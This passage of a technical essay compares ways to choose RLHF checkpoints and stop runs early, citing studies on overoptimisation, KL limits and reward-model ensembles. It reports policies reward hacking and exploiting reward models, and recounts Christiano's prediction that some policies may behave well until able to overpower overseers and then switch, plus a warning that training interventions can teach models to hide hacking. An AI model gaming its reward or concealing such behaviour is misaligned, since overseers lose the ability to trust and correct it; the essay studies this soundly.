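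The same is true in RLHF. Picking the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward assumes that the reward model is still reliable on answers from late in training, and using a separate judge assumes the same of the judge. Two teams could run identical training and get different failure rates because one made a better assumption.

This argument supports the selected-checkpoint definition, but not the best-checkpoint one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use the term "oracle selection" for choosing a model by its results on the test domain, and they do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark methods. When they used it for comparison, they allowed each algorithm only 20 looks at the test domain and disallowed early stopping, considering only the final checkpoint of each run. The best-checkpoint failure rate is also an oracle result. It is a lower limit that a team can reach only if its selection rule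 finds a passing checkpoint in every run that has one.

Oracle selection can make a method look much better than it is. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites a finding about Colored MNIST, a set of coloured images of digits. Most of the gains that specialised methods had shown on this dataset vanished when researchers stopped using the test environment for selection.

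Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also repeated their whole study three times, drawing new training settings, starting weights and data splits each time. Measuring a selected-checkpoint failure rate requires similar repetition. If a team repeats the training but reuses one small set of evaluation questions, it has not measured how much its choices depend on those questions.

Someone who favours judging the run can accept that only the chosen model matters but still object that its score may be the wrong measure. For instance, a team may want a checkpoint to train further. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a 30-billion-parameter model taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes of supervised training. The runs that started from passes 1 and 16 eventually collapsed. Before reinforcement learning, the pass-16 model had solved more problems on a single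 attempt than the pass-8 model, so a team choosing between them by that score would have picked the worse starting point.

A team that takes the checkpoint view can respond by defining quality by the model's intended use. If the model is going to receive more training, q should measure how that training turns out. This definition is sensible, but measuring q takes a lot of compute because the team has to train from each candidate checkpoint.

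### The case for judging the run

A method's success can spike and later collapse, so *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both peak and final success for policies trained to control a simulated robot arm. When training used the task's main reward from the start, average peak success over eight seeds was 0.215 and average final success was 0.022. A short warm-up on an easier reward raised the average peak to 0.389 and the final average to 0.163.

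The choice of measure also changed the ranking of the methods. Smoothing the change of reward after the short warm-up gave the second-highest peak success, 0.314, but a final success of only 0.036. A longer warm-up peaked at 0.233 and ended at 0.089. These peaks are averages of each run's best result, so luck probably contributed to them. A supporter of the checkpoint view could reply that a copy saved at a real peak remains good however short the peak was. The sustained criterion is a compromise because it requires more than one good result but doesn't require the run to end well.

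A more serious objection is that a team may be unable to tell which checkpoint is good. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) studied world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions, and the controllers that depend on them. Five of eight runs with identical code but different random seeds collapsed. Validation loss kept improving as these runs collapsed, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have favoured the bad late models. In one comparison, the run with the worst validation loss late in training earned by far the most reward.

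These runs could contain a good checkpoint that a team couldn't find from the loss. If the team had no other signal, knowing that its best-checkpoint failure rate was low wouldn't help.

But the collapse was obvious once the controllers acted in their environment and earned less reward. The selection problem arose from trying to choose among them without running them. In RLHF, the closest equivalent to running them is having people read the answers, which is possible but expensive. How often cheaper signals find a good checkpoint has to be measured, and it can differ between kinds of training.

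On the run view, a decline is also evidence about the objective. In overoptimisation, updates past the peak make the policy worse. Keeping the step 600 checkpoint avoids that damage but doesn't fix the reward model's errors. A later project that uses the same reward model with a stronger optimiser or longer training can run into them again.

One possible reply comes from Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which says that the loss functions used in RLHF suit local optimisation and cause problems when relied on globally. If so, stopping early is part of using the objective correctly, much as the KL penalty is.

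The reply works only if the team knows where the reliable region ends. The peak depends on the reward model, so a stopping point that worked for one reward model may not work for the next. If a team finds the end of the region only by watching human ratings fall, it was protected mostly by the ratings rather than by the objective.

A failure at the end of a run is not always evidence against the objective. For example, changing the reward would not have addressed the likely cause of the collapses that Song and colleagues studied.

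### Are reward-model failures mostly harmless?

Another, longer-term argument for the run view is that if a method has to be stopped early, developers can't use it to gain more ability from more training. This was one of the issues in a forum debate about whether errors in reward models are dangerous at all.

The debate followed Adam Gleave's 2023 post *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Many AI safety plans use a helper model to train or check the main model, and Gleave argued that these plans will fail if the main model exploits the helper. He rated reinforcement learning on a learned reward model as high-risk because training gives the policy a strong incentive to exploit the reward model.

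Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed in the comments. He expected a policy that exploited its reward model to be less useful, but not dangerous. Such failures don't require a clever model, so he thought they would show up early in the development of AI, while models are still fairly weak, and that companies would have strong commercial reasons to fix them.

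Greenblatt also thought that RLHF could work with a flawed reward model. The reward model only has to be accurate about answers that the current policy is likely to give. If people keep rating those answers, their feedback corrects each exploit after the policy finds it. On this view, a weak reward model mainly increases how much human feedback training needs.

Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary RLHF with repeated rounds of feedback. He thought that, at worst, the policy would keep moving from one exploit to another and be useless, though probably not very dangerous. He also agreed that a flawed reward model does not matter if the feedback has led to a good final policy, which is close to the checkpoint view.

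Gleave and Greenblatt disagreed about how much feedback would be enough. Gleave thought the amount could grow exponentially if people had to correct most exploits individually. He was especially concerned about training models to do things that no human can do. A model cannot learn such abilities from human text alone, so it might need far more reinforcement learning. People could not supply ratings fast enough, and the policy would exploit the reward model in the meantime. Greenblatt replied that developers could keep collecting ratings during training, and that larger models seemed to need less feedback.

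Gleave also worried that rewarding bad behaviour, even for a while, might have lasting effects by strengthening some part of the model that works against its developers. Later corrections could remove that part or teach it to fool the training process. Greenblatt saw no good reason to expect that occasional training on exploits would change a model's wider behaviour much, and Gleave said his own view did not depend on this point.

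To reduce the risk, Gleave suggested that developers train the policy, use human feedback on the result to improve the reward model, and then retrain the policy from its previous checkpoint with the improved reward model. They could repeat this until people approved of the result, so that the policy they kept had never received reward for the bad behaviour. Gleave expected this to need much more feedback than ordinary RLHF. Greenblatt asked what safety benefit it would bring, since the amount of feedback was the only issue that seemed important to him.

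Under this procedure, a decline in the discarded stretch of training would provide data. Under an endpoint definition, that stretch would count as a failure even though the procedure was working as intended.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, gave a reason to doubt that failures will always show early. In a discussion under his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he predicted that some policies will behave well until they can overpower their overseers, then "abruptly switch" to reward hacking. Every checkpoint before the switch could pass the bar. He also thought researchers could deliberately produce weak versions of this behaviour and learn from them.

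These are all predictions and arguments with little experimental evidence behind them. Greenblatt's argument is most convincing for errors that people can easily see. Any reader would notice that the overoptimised summaries with tripled question marks were bad, and a team could then go back to an earlier checkpoint. The argument is less convincing for errors that also fool the raters, because more ratings do not help and people choosing a checkpoint may prefer the bad one.

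### Which definition answers which question

The selected-checkpoint rate is the relevant one for someone who wants a usable model, because it describes what a team would get. The best-checkpoint rate shows what the same runs could have provided with perfect selection. Reporting both lets a team see whether to work on its evaluation or its training.

A team has to test both models on the same questions to measure what selection gains over keeping the last checkpoint. *RLiD* (2026), which trained agents to solve Sokoban puzzles, reports final and validation-selected checkpoints separately and does not use its holdout puzzles to choose either. But it tested the final checkpoints on 1,024 puzzles and the selected ones on a different benchmark of 128, so the difference between the scores does not measure the effect of selection.

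The endpoint rate is a better guide to stability, as long as the team states the length of the runs, but it mixes runs that got worse with runs that never got good. In the 20-run example, 11 runs end below the bar, but only seven of them declined. A more direct measure of instability is the share of runs that fell below the bar after passing it, which here is seven of the 16 that ever passed, or 44 per cent. A graph of the share of runs above the bar at each step would be more useful, because readers could see what a shorter or longer run would have given.

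Judging stability also requires repeated runs, because a team that trains once cannot know whether another run would end the same way. In the world-model experiments, one seed peaked at a reward of 99.0 on one type of graphics card, then fell to an average of −31.9 over its last ten evaluations. On another type of card, the same seed peaked at 168.0 and ended at 157.6. In the collapses that Song and colleagues studied, by contrast, different seeds gave the same outcome.

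The four rates don't show on their own whether the objective is sound, because they leave out the proxy reward. A team also needs the proxy reward's curve to tell overoptimisation from a collapse.

A good result doesn't prove that the objective was sound either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained language models with random rewards, which contain no information about whether an answer is correct. Four of the eight random-reward runs that started from one late OLMo-3 checkpoint improved by more than ten percentage points, and the best reached 90 per cent accuracy. Both runs with correct rewards reached 100 per cent. The starting model evidently had abilities that training could bring out even with random rewards.

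To test the objective itself, a team could continue some runs well past the checkpoint it plans to release and have people rate the later models. It could also train a few runs with random rewards. If those runs improve just as much, the reward model contributed little to the good checkpoint.

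## Rules for stopping a run early

A team can end a run when more training seems more likely to damage the model than to improve it. This is harder than choosing among saved checkpoints afterwards, because the team doesn't know how the model would change during the rest of the run. Stopping too late wastes computing time, but the team can go back to an earlier checkpoint if it saved a good one and can recognise it. If the team stops too early, it never trains the better model unless it notices the mistake and resumes the run.

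### A fixed number of steps

The simplest rule is to fix the number of updates in advance. This requires no measurements during the run, only a guess about when quality will start to fall, usually based on earlier runs.

DeepSeek used a limit of this kind when it trained its reasoning model R1. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the second stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and rewards from learned preference models were used only in the last 400. Before that, the rewards came from fixed rules, such as checking whether a mathematical answer was correct. DeepSeek had found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In its example, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell.

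DeepSeek's policy exploited errors in the reward model for helpfulness, despite the precautions the team had taken in training that model. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each of the 66,000 training pairs four times, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. The team also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

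This example supports setting a limit, but not 400 in particular, because the graph doesn't compare different limits. Codeforces measures programming ability, so the drop in score shows that the model's reasoning got worse, but not when people would have started to like its answers less.

A fixed limit stops a run at the wrong time if the decline starts earlier or later than expected. In *SimHack*, a study of reinforcement learning for coding, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the step at which detectable reward hacking took over varied substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs. The rate of hacking at the start of training was not enough to predict that step.

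Before training, Deng and colleagues predict the range of steps in which hacking is likely to begin. They train a simulator on a handful of smaller runs, then use it to generate simulated runs of the planned recipe. A team could use these simulated runs to set a step limit with a chosen level of risk. Deng and colleagues used them to compare orderings of the same training material, and found orderings that allowed 96.6 per cent more training before hacking took over. The method works only if hacking can be detected in the smaller runs. This is easier in coding than in RLHF, where people may have to read the answers to detect it.

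### A limit on KL

A KL limit stops the run once the policy has moved a set distance from the starting model. Unlike a step limit, it stops a faster-moving run after fewer steps. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policy size barely changed the KL distance at which performance peaked, so a team might be able to find the right limit with a small policy and apply it to a larger one.

The KL limit does not carry over to a different reward model. In the earlier numerical example, a modest improvement in the reward model moved the peak from a KL of 20 to 106. Keeping the limit of 20 with the better reward model would achieve 80 per cent of the gain available with that model, while using a limit of 106 with the worse one would retain only 38 per cent of its best gain. KL can also grow through changes unrelated to the reward, in which case the limit stops the run too early.

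The limit also needs a fixed reference point. In its first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL measured how far the policy had moved since the last replacement, not since the start.

Many RLHF projects use a KL penalty instead of a hard limit, and the penalty can have much the same effect. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of KL. Write a for the proxy reward gained per unit of distance and c for the penalty coefficient. The penalised reward is then roughly

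a·d − c·d²

which is highest at d = a/(2c). Beyond that distance, moving further costs more in penalty than it earns in reward, so training settles there. A larger coefficient makes it settle closer to the starting model.

Gao and colleagues tested this by training a policy with several penalties, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score levelled off earlier with a penalty, but a penalised policy was no better than an unpenalised one that had moved equally far, which is why they compared the penalty to early stopping. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score, so it widened the gap between the two.

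If this finding holds, choosing a penalty coefficient amounts to choosing a stopping point. Under the PPO formula, a coefficient half the ideal size doubles the distance at which training settles and leaves 61 per cent of the best gain, while one twice the ideal size halves the distance and leaves 85 per cent. The penalty still has a practical advantage, because the exact step at which the run ends matters less once the policy has settled.

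Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO hyperparameters, the settings a team chooses before training, and warned that these could affect their results, so the equivalence between a KL penalty and early stopping may not hold for other settings. They also could not explain why PPO's limit on each update, which indirectly slows movement away from the starting model, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did. The way a team restrains the policy may therefore matter, as well as how far the policy moves.

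### A plateau in the loss

Another rule stops the run when the training loss has almost stopped improving. This makes sense in supervised training, where a lower loss means better predictions of the training answers. In reinforcement learning, the loss is much more weakly connected to answer quality. In GRPO, for example, the relative scores within a group always add up to zero, so just before an update the main part of the objective is zero however good or bad the answers are.

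*EvalStop* tested a loss rule in a simulated cloud platform that trains models for several customers. The rule stopped a job when its loss had improved by less than 2 per cent over three checkpoints. Of the jobs it stopped, 57 per cent had reward hacking, about the same share as among all RLHF jobs on the platform, so picking RLHF jobs at random would have worked about as well.

The simulator gave hacking and healthy jobs the same kind of loss curve, so this failure was built into the test and is not evidence that loss is uninformative in real runs.

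### Consecutive declines on a held-out evaluation

*EvalStop* recommends stopping a job when its score on a held-out evaluation falls for k evaluations in a row. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to processors, stops the job, frees its processors and keeps the best checkpoint. For RLHF, the paper recommends k = 2.

The table compares this rule with the alternatives on a platform where 80 per cent of the jobs were RLHF. Precision is the share of stopped jobs that had reward hacking. Recall is the share of jobs with reward hacking that the rule stopped, and the false-positive rate is the share of jobs without reward hacking that it stopped.

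| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Planned computing saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 50% of planned length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 46.5% |
| Stop at 65% of planned length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| Loss plateau | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 3.2% |
| Two consecutive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |

The published false-positive rate understates how often the fixed-point rules stopped healthy RLHF jobs. Those rules stop every RLHF job, so the rate among healthy ones must be 100 per cent. The published figure of 64.5 per cent makes sense only if it also counts the platform's LoRA and DPO jobs, which the rules left alone. With 160 RLHF jobs out of 200, a precision of 57.1 per cent means that about 69 of the stopped jobs were healthy. Counting the other 40 jobs as healthy too gives 69 stopped out of 109, or 63 per cent, which is close to the published rate.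 By the same arithmetic, the two-decline rule stopped about 2 per cent of the healthy RLHF jobs.

All these figures depend on the simulator's assumptions, which make 60 per cent of RLHF jobs hack and leave 40 per cent healthy. In the hacking jobs, the evaluation score peaked between 55 and 75 per cent of the way through and then fell. In the healthy jobs, it rose until the end, apart from noise. The results show only that the rule can separate these two kinds of curve when random noise is the only error in the evaluation. They are not evidence of how often real RLHF runs fail. *EvalStop* names a test on records of real training runs as the main missing validation.

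The simulator also left out RLHF runs whose quality levels off. If only independent noise separates their scores, any three successive scores have a one in six chance of being in falling order. Over ten evaluations, a rule that stops after two consecutive declines has a 77 per cent chance of a false alarm. Requiring three consecutive declines reduces that chance to 23 per cent. A false alarm does little harm if quality has levelled off. It does more harm if quality was still rising, but too slowly to show through the noise.

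The rule can also miss a real decline. Scores of 80, 78, 79, 77, 78 and 76 fall by four points overall, but each small rise resets the counter, so the run continues.

Larger evaluations reduce both problems. When the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.01, the rule made no mistakes in the simulator. Recall fell to 88.9 per cent at 0.05 and to 69.6 per cent at 0.12, where the false-positive rate was 14 per cent. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, a standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to about 100 pass-or-fail questions, and 0.01 to about 2,500.

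The rule also needs frequent evaluations. The simulated RLHF jobs were normally evaluated every 15 per cent of their planned length, which left little time for consecutive declines after the peak. With k = 4, the rule stopped only two of the 200 jobs. With k = 2, evaluating every 5 per cent raised the computing saved from 9.9 to 24.1 per cent, while evaluating every 30 per cent lowered it to 0.7 per cent.

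### A second reward model

When no benchmark fits the task, a team can get the held-out score from a second reward model trained on separate comparisons, as in the split-data experiment of Bai and colleagues. The team stops the run when the second model's score falls while the training reward keeps rising.

A fall in the second score is better evidence of a decline than a widening gap between the two scores. Random errors in the first reward model inflate its score even while true quality is still improving, so a rule that stops the run at a certain gap can do so too early.

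The more serious error is to stop too late or not at all, which can happen when the two reward models share a bias. Gao and colleagues mention the substantial correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to the real world.

Splitting the comparisons between two reward models also gives each less data to train on. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models on the same full set of comparisons because using less data made them perform worse. The models differed only in their random seeds, but when a policy trained against the average of five, the variance among their scores almost tripled during training. A team could treat growing disagreement as a warning, although Coste and colleagues did not use it to stop runs.

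There is some evidence from actual RLHF that stopping on a warning signal can help. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector called MOP to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. GPT-4 judged the resulting model substantially better than one trained with the same ordinary reward model and no stopping rule. It also beat a model trained with a KL penalty, which the paper attributes to the penalty restricting where the policy could move. If Gao and colleagues are right, a well-chosen penalty should do about as well as a well-timed stop, so the penalty in this comparison may have been the wrong size.

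Another advantage of using a detector only for stopping is that its output does not affect the reward, so the updates do not directly favour answers that fool it. Deng and colleagues warn that interventions during training can encourage models to hide their reward hacking.

### Stopping while improvement is guaranteed

These rules can all let a run continue after quality has started to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that provably avoids this if the team knows a limit on how far the proxy reward differs from the true reward.

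A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions given less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. A reward function corresponds to a direction in that space, because the total reward grows as the point moves that way. The proxy and the true reward are therefore two directions with an angle θ between them. If θ is zero, both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

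If θ is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises while the policy can move straight in the proxy's direction. But an action's frequency cannot fall below zero, so once training has eliminated an action, the policy has to turn and move along the boundary of what is possible. This still raises the proxy reward, though by less per unit of distance, and it may lower the true reward.

Suppose the policy now moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. Its angle to the true reward's direction is then at most φ + θ. The true reward cannot fall if this sum is 90 degrees or less, that is, when cos φ ≥ sin θ. Cos φ equals the proxy reward gained per unit of distance divided by the greatest possible gain per unit of distance, so the team can calculate it without knowing the true reward. The rule stops the run when this ratio drops below sin θ. If θ is 30 degrees, training continues while the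 proxy reward rises at no less than half the greatest possible rate. If θ is 60 degrees, the minimum is 87 per cent.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and not on language models. They compared policies produced by increasingly strong optimisation. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The rule prevented the decline in every case, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment.

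The guarantee gives up a lot of reward because it covers every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy, including the least favourable one. Training past the stopping point would usually lower only one of these possible rewards and raise most of the others, so the team gives up a probable improvement to rule out a decline that may be unlikely. In about four-fifths of the experiments, there was no decline to prevent, so stopping early could not help. Stopping early lost less reward when θ was small.

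The angle is very hard to know for a language model because it depends on the rewards for all possible responses, most of which look nothing like the answers that people have compared. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. However, experts mostly see current policies' answers, whereas overoptimisation comes from errors on answers that later policies will give. If the team's limit on the angle is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as training without the rule. If the limit is much too high, the run stops almost as soon as the policy has to turn.

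The team would also have to estimate how often the policy takes each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far and the action is the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses. The team can approximate the frequencies by sampling, but Karwowski and colleagues expect that this could take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates.

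### Making the decline less steep

Some methods try to change the quality curve so that the timing of the stop matters less. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tried this with their ensembles of five reward models. One version used the lowest of the five scores as the policy's reward, and another used the average score minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. In both versions, when one model scored an answer too high, the error raised the policy's reward much less.

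The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some experiments, the team deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to simulate disagreement among human raters. With PPO and no KL penalty, both ensemble methods reduced the decline in the gold score but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the decline without noticeably lowering quality.

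With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a penalty coefficient of 0.2, 20 times as large, and the final quality was significantly lower. This fits the comparison with early stopping, since a strong penalty can halt the policy before it gains much. The ensembles seem to have improved the curve itself, which a penalty alone did not do in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

If the curve stays flat after its peak, the last checkpoint is almost as good as the best one, so the endpoint and best-checkpoint failure rates are close and a simple step limit is much less risky. But most of these PPO runs lasted only 3,000 steps, so the decline might have appeared later. The five reward models were also trained on the same comparisons and could share any bias in them. A team that puts all its reward models into the training reward has no separate one to use to check for such a bias.

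Retraining the reward model between rounds can also help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found, using a gold reward model, that overoptimisation shrank from round to round. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust approach, but it left less flexibility for optimisation. Each restart is in effect a new run against a new reward model, so the team has to decide again when to stop.

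## Choosing among saved checkpoints

A team can save checkpoints throughout the run and compare them afterwards instead of deciding when to stop. It then has to tell similar models apart, often with a limited number of test questions.

### The procedure and the choices it leaves open

The team saves K checkpoints during the run and scores each one's answers to a selection set of questions, which must not overlap with the training data. It keeps the checkpoint with the best score and measures it on a test set of questions that were not used in training or selection. The separate test matters because the best score may be partly due to luck on the selection questions.

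Scoring is usually the main expense. Ten checkpoints and 300 questions make 3,000 answers to generate and judge, which is cheap with an automated judge but expensive with human raters. Storage also costs money. A team can save space by keeping only the highest-scoring checkpoint so far, but that commits it to one way of scoring. If it later discovers that its judge favours long answers, it can't rescore the discarded checkpoints to find one it prefers.

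The save interval matters little when quality changes smoothly. Under the PPO formula, a run that peaks at step 600 but has saves only at steps 500 and 700 loses less than 2 per cent of its best gain. The interval matters more when quality fluctuates, but with a fixed evaluation budget, scoring more checkpoints leaves fewer questions for each.

Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, faced this trade-off with controllers for simulated robots. They limited the resources used for evaluation to a set share of those used for training, and tried between 5 and 500 test episodes per policy. Using more episodes generally led to worse choices, because evaluations were further apart and missed good policies. Five episodes already ranked the policies much as 500 did, with average rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.98. But a robot-control episode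 can contain 1,000 actions, so it carries far more information than one pass-or-fail question. Five pass-or-fail questions would be almost useless for ranking language models.

Small selection sets also produce ties. With 32 pass-or-fail questions there are only 33 possible scores, so several checkpoints will often share the top score. The code that Echevarrieta and colleagues used replaces the stored policy only when a later one scores strictly higher, so it keeps the earliest policy with the top score. This is a reasonable default for RLHF too, since an earlier checkpoint has usually moved less from the starting model and had less time to exploit the reward model.

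Smoothing replaces each checkpoint's score with an average over that checkpoint and its neighbours. If six checkpoints score 70, 78, 71, 76, 77 and 75, the second has the highest single score. After averaging each score with the ones on either side, the fifth is highest because its neighbours also scored well. Smoothing protects against choosing a checkpoint for a lucky score, but it can miss a real but narrow peak. Echevarrieta and colleagues warn that a smoothed curve can make the last policy look like the best one when an earlier policy was better.

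### InstructGPT's choice of score

The choice of score can matter more than any of these details. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's supervised model for 16 passes through the demonstrations, then chose the final model by its reward-model score on validation prompts from users whose data they had kept out of training. If they had chosen by validation loss, they would have picked a much earlier model.

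The team selected checkpoints the same way for two comparison models, which it made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the public datasets FLAN and T0. For each, it kept the checkpoint with the highest reward-model score on the validation set. This made the comparison fairer, because selecting the best checkpoint for only some of the models would have given them an advantage.

The reward model's score was a reasonable measure of these models because supervised training had not optimised for it. It is a poor guide to checkpoints from the later PPO stage, which trains the policy to increase that score. If the policy overoptimises, choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward will mean keeping the last one.

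### The best policy and the one returned

Echevarrieta and colleagues measured how much the choice of rule matters when the reward is sound. They trained policies with PPO on seven simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk, with 30 random seeds for each task. They used no human preferences or learned reward model. To find the best policy in each run, they ran every policy from the same 500 starting states and treated its average return (the total reward per episode) as its true quality.

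They compared three rules that software libraries for reinforcement learning commonly use:

- *Last* returns the final policy.
- *Train* returns the policy with the highest average return over recent training episodes, here the latest 50.
- *Validation* returns the policy with the highest average return over separate test episodes, here five per policy, with evaluation limited to about 20 per cent of the cost of training.

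To describe how far a run has declined, they defined its degradation as

δ = ( f(best) − f(last) ) / ( f(best) − min{ f(last), mean } )

where f is the true return and the mean covers every policy so far. Degradation is 0 if the last policy is the best one and 1 if the last policy has fallen to the run's average or below. With a best return of 100, a mean of 40 and a last return of 70, it is 30/60, or 0.5.

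A run can have a high degradation value even if its final model keeps most of the best gain. If the run in the opening example follows the PPO formula, its last checkpoint keeps 61 per cent of the best gain, but its average over the whole run is about 81 per cent, so its degradation is 1, the maximum. Runs that climb quickly and then decline slowly can easily get high values.

The accuracy of a selection rule is

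α = ( f(selected) − f(worst) ) / ( f(best) − f(worst) )

so it is 1 when the rule finds the best policy and 0 when it picks the worst. For the validation rule, "best" includes the policies that the run could have reached if the time spent on evaluation had gone into more training. The rule therefore has to make up for its own cost.

Typical degradation varied widely between tasks, from a median of 0.02 for the spacecraft to 0.44 for one of the walking robots. The team divided each run into early, middle and late stages, which gave 21 combinations of task and stage. The last policy and the train rule each had a median accuracy of at least 0.75 in 20 of them, and the validation rule did in all 21. In most cases, keeping the last policy therefore lost some of the available return, but not much. The exception was the early stage of training a four-legged "ant", where the last policy typically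 recovered less than a quarter of the available return.

Keeping the last policy also wasted training time. The team measured how far into the run a policy at least as good as the selected one first appeared. When the last policy was selected, the median was above 75 per cent of the run in only 6 of the 21 combinations, compared with 19 when the policy was selected by validation. In the other 15, the run had typically matched the quality of its final policy by the 75 per cent point.

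The table shows how often one rule chose a better policy than another, leaving out ties.

| Degradation | Validation beats last | Validation beats train | Train beats last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 66% | 75% | 44% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95% | 88% | 61% |
| Above 0.75 | 100% | 92% | 80% |

The first column rises partly because of how degradation is defined. Degradation measures how far the last policy is below the best one, so when it is high, almost any sensible choice will beat the last policy. The comparison between validation and train is less affected by this, and validation still did better as degradation rose. The percentages count wins of any size, so they don't show how much better the chosen policies were.

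The train rule did poorly because its 50 episodes came from a series of changing policies, so its estimate lagged behind a sudden drop. Training episodes also contain random exploratory actions that are absent from the test episodes. These problems arose even though the reward measured exactly what the task required. A team that chooses an RLHF checkpoint by its training reward faces the same problems and also the reward model's errors.

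The results probably overstate the accuracy of the train and validation rules slightly, because the team chose the rules' settings, such as the episode counts of 50 and five, by comparing accuracy on the same runs. The effect is likely to be small, since accuracy did not differ much between the best settings for each task and the settings shared across tasks.

### Choosing from the training logs

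Scoring every checkpoint of a language model takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a rule that uses only the records that training already produces. The rule favours the checkpoint that earned the most reward on the questions where the model was least certain of its answers.

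For an answer a with T tokens to question s, the uncertainty is the average negative log-probability of its tokens:

U(a) = −(1/T) Σ log p(aₜ | earlier tokens, s)

A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7. During training the model writes eight answers to each question, and the rule averages their uncertainty. It then looks at the questions from the last 100 steps before the checkpoint and keeps the p per cent with the highest uncertainty. The checkpoint's score is

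Score(C) = average of R(s) over those questions

where R(s) is the average reward of the eight answers to question s. Like the train rule in the control experiments, this score describes a series of recent policies, not just the checkpoint itself.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the rule on three models with at most about 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on mathematics problems using GRPO and verifiable rewards, with three training sets and three random seeds per set. They saved 10 checkpoints from each 1,000-step run and tested the chosen checkpoints on four mathematics benchmarks. According to the abstract, the method "consistently identifies checkpoints with stronger generalization".

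The published tables support a weaker claim. They contain 36 comparisons with the last checkpoint, one for each combination of model, training set and benchmark. The next table shows how often the selected checkpoints had a higher or lower average score than the last ones. Two rows exclude MATH-500 because the team used that benchmark to choose p.

| Selection rule | Benchmarks | Higher than last | Equal | Lower than last |
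|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-guided | All four | 24 | 2 | 10 |
| Uncertainty-guided | Without MATH-500 | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| Highest validation reward | All four | 14 | 3 | 19 |
| Highest validation reward | Without MATH-500 | 8 | 2 | 17 |

On the three benchmarks not used for tuning, the uncertainty rule beat the last checkpoint 16 times and lost nine times. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, a result at least this good would occur about 11 per cent of the time. The comparisons also share models and training runs, so they provide less evidence than 25 independent ones.

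In 24 of the 36 comparisons, the gap was no larger than the greater of the two standard deviations across seeds. Of the 12 larger gaps, 10 favoured the uncertainty rule, which is some evidence that it helps, but five of those 10 were on MATH-500. The biggest gain, 9.2 percentage points, came on a competition test with at most 50 problems, so it amounts to fewer than five extra correct answers per run.

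With three seeds, even a gap of more than one standard deviation can easily be luck. But comparing the spread of scores at each checkpoint separately can hide a real effect, because each seed's two checkpoints come from the same run, and a good run tends to raise both scores. The difference between checkpoints within each run, averaged over many more seeds, would be more informative.

The rule's score is also based on very few questions. With eight questions per step, a window of 100 steps contains 800. For one model, the rule used only the hardest 3 per cent of these, or 24 questions. Nguyen and colleagues found that a window of only 10 steps, which leaves two or three questions at that share, worked about as well in most of their tests on that model. A score based on so few questions could hardly identify the best of 10 checkpoints reliably, so the checkpoints in those runs may not have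 differed much.

In more than half of the comparisons, choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation reward did worse than keeping the last one. The questions used for selection matched the training data, while the benchmarks were different and often harder. A selection set has to resemble the model's intended use, and this one may not have been close enough.

### When the final checkpoint is hard to beat

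*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) is a larger study that gives a more precise estimate of what selection adds. It covers 75 completed runs, mostly on mathematics, using models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each run saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, giving 10 to 31 candidates. The median accuracy gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points.

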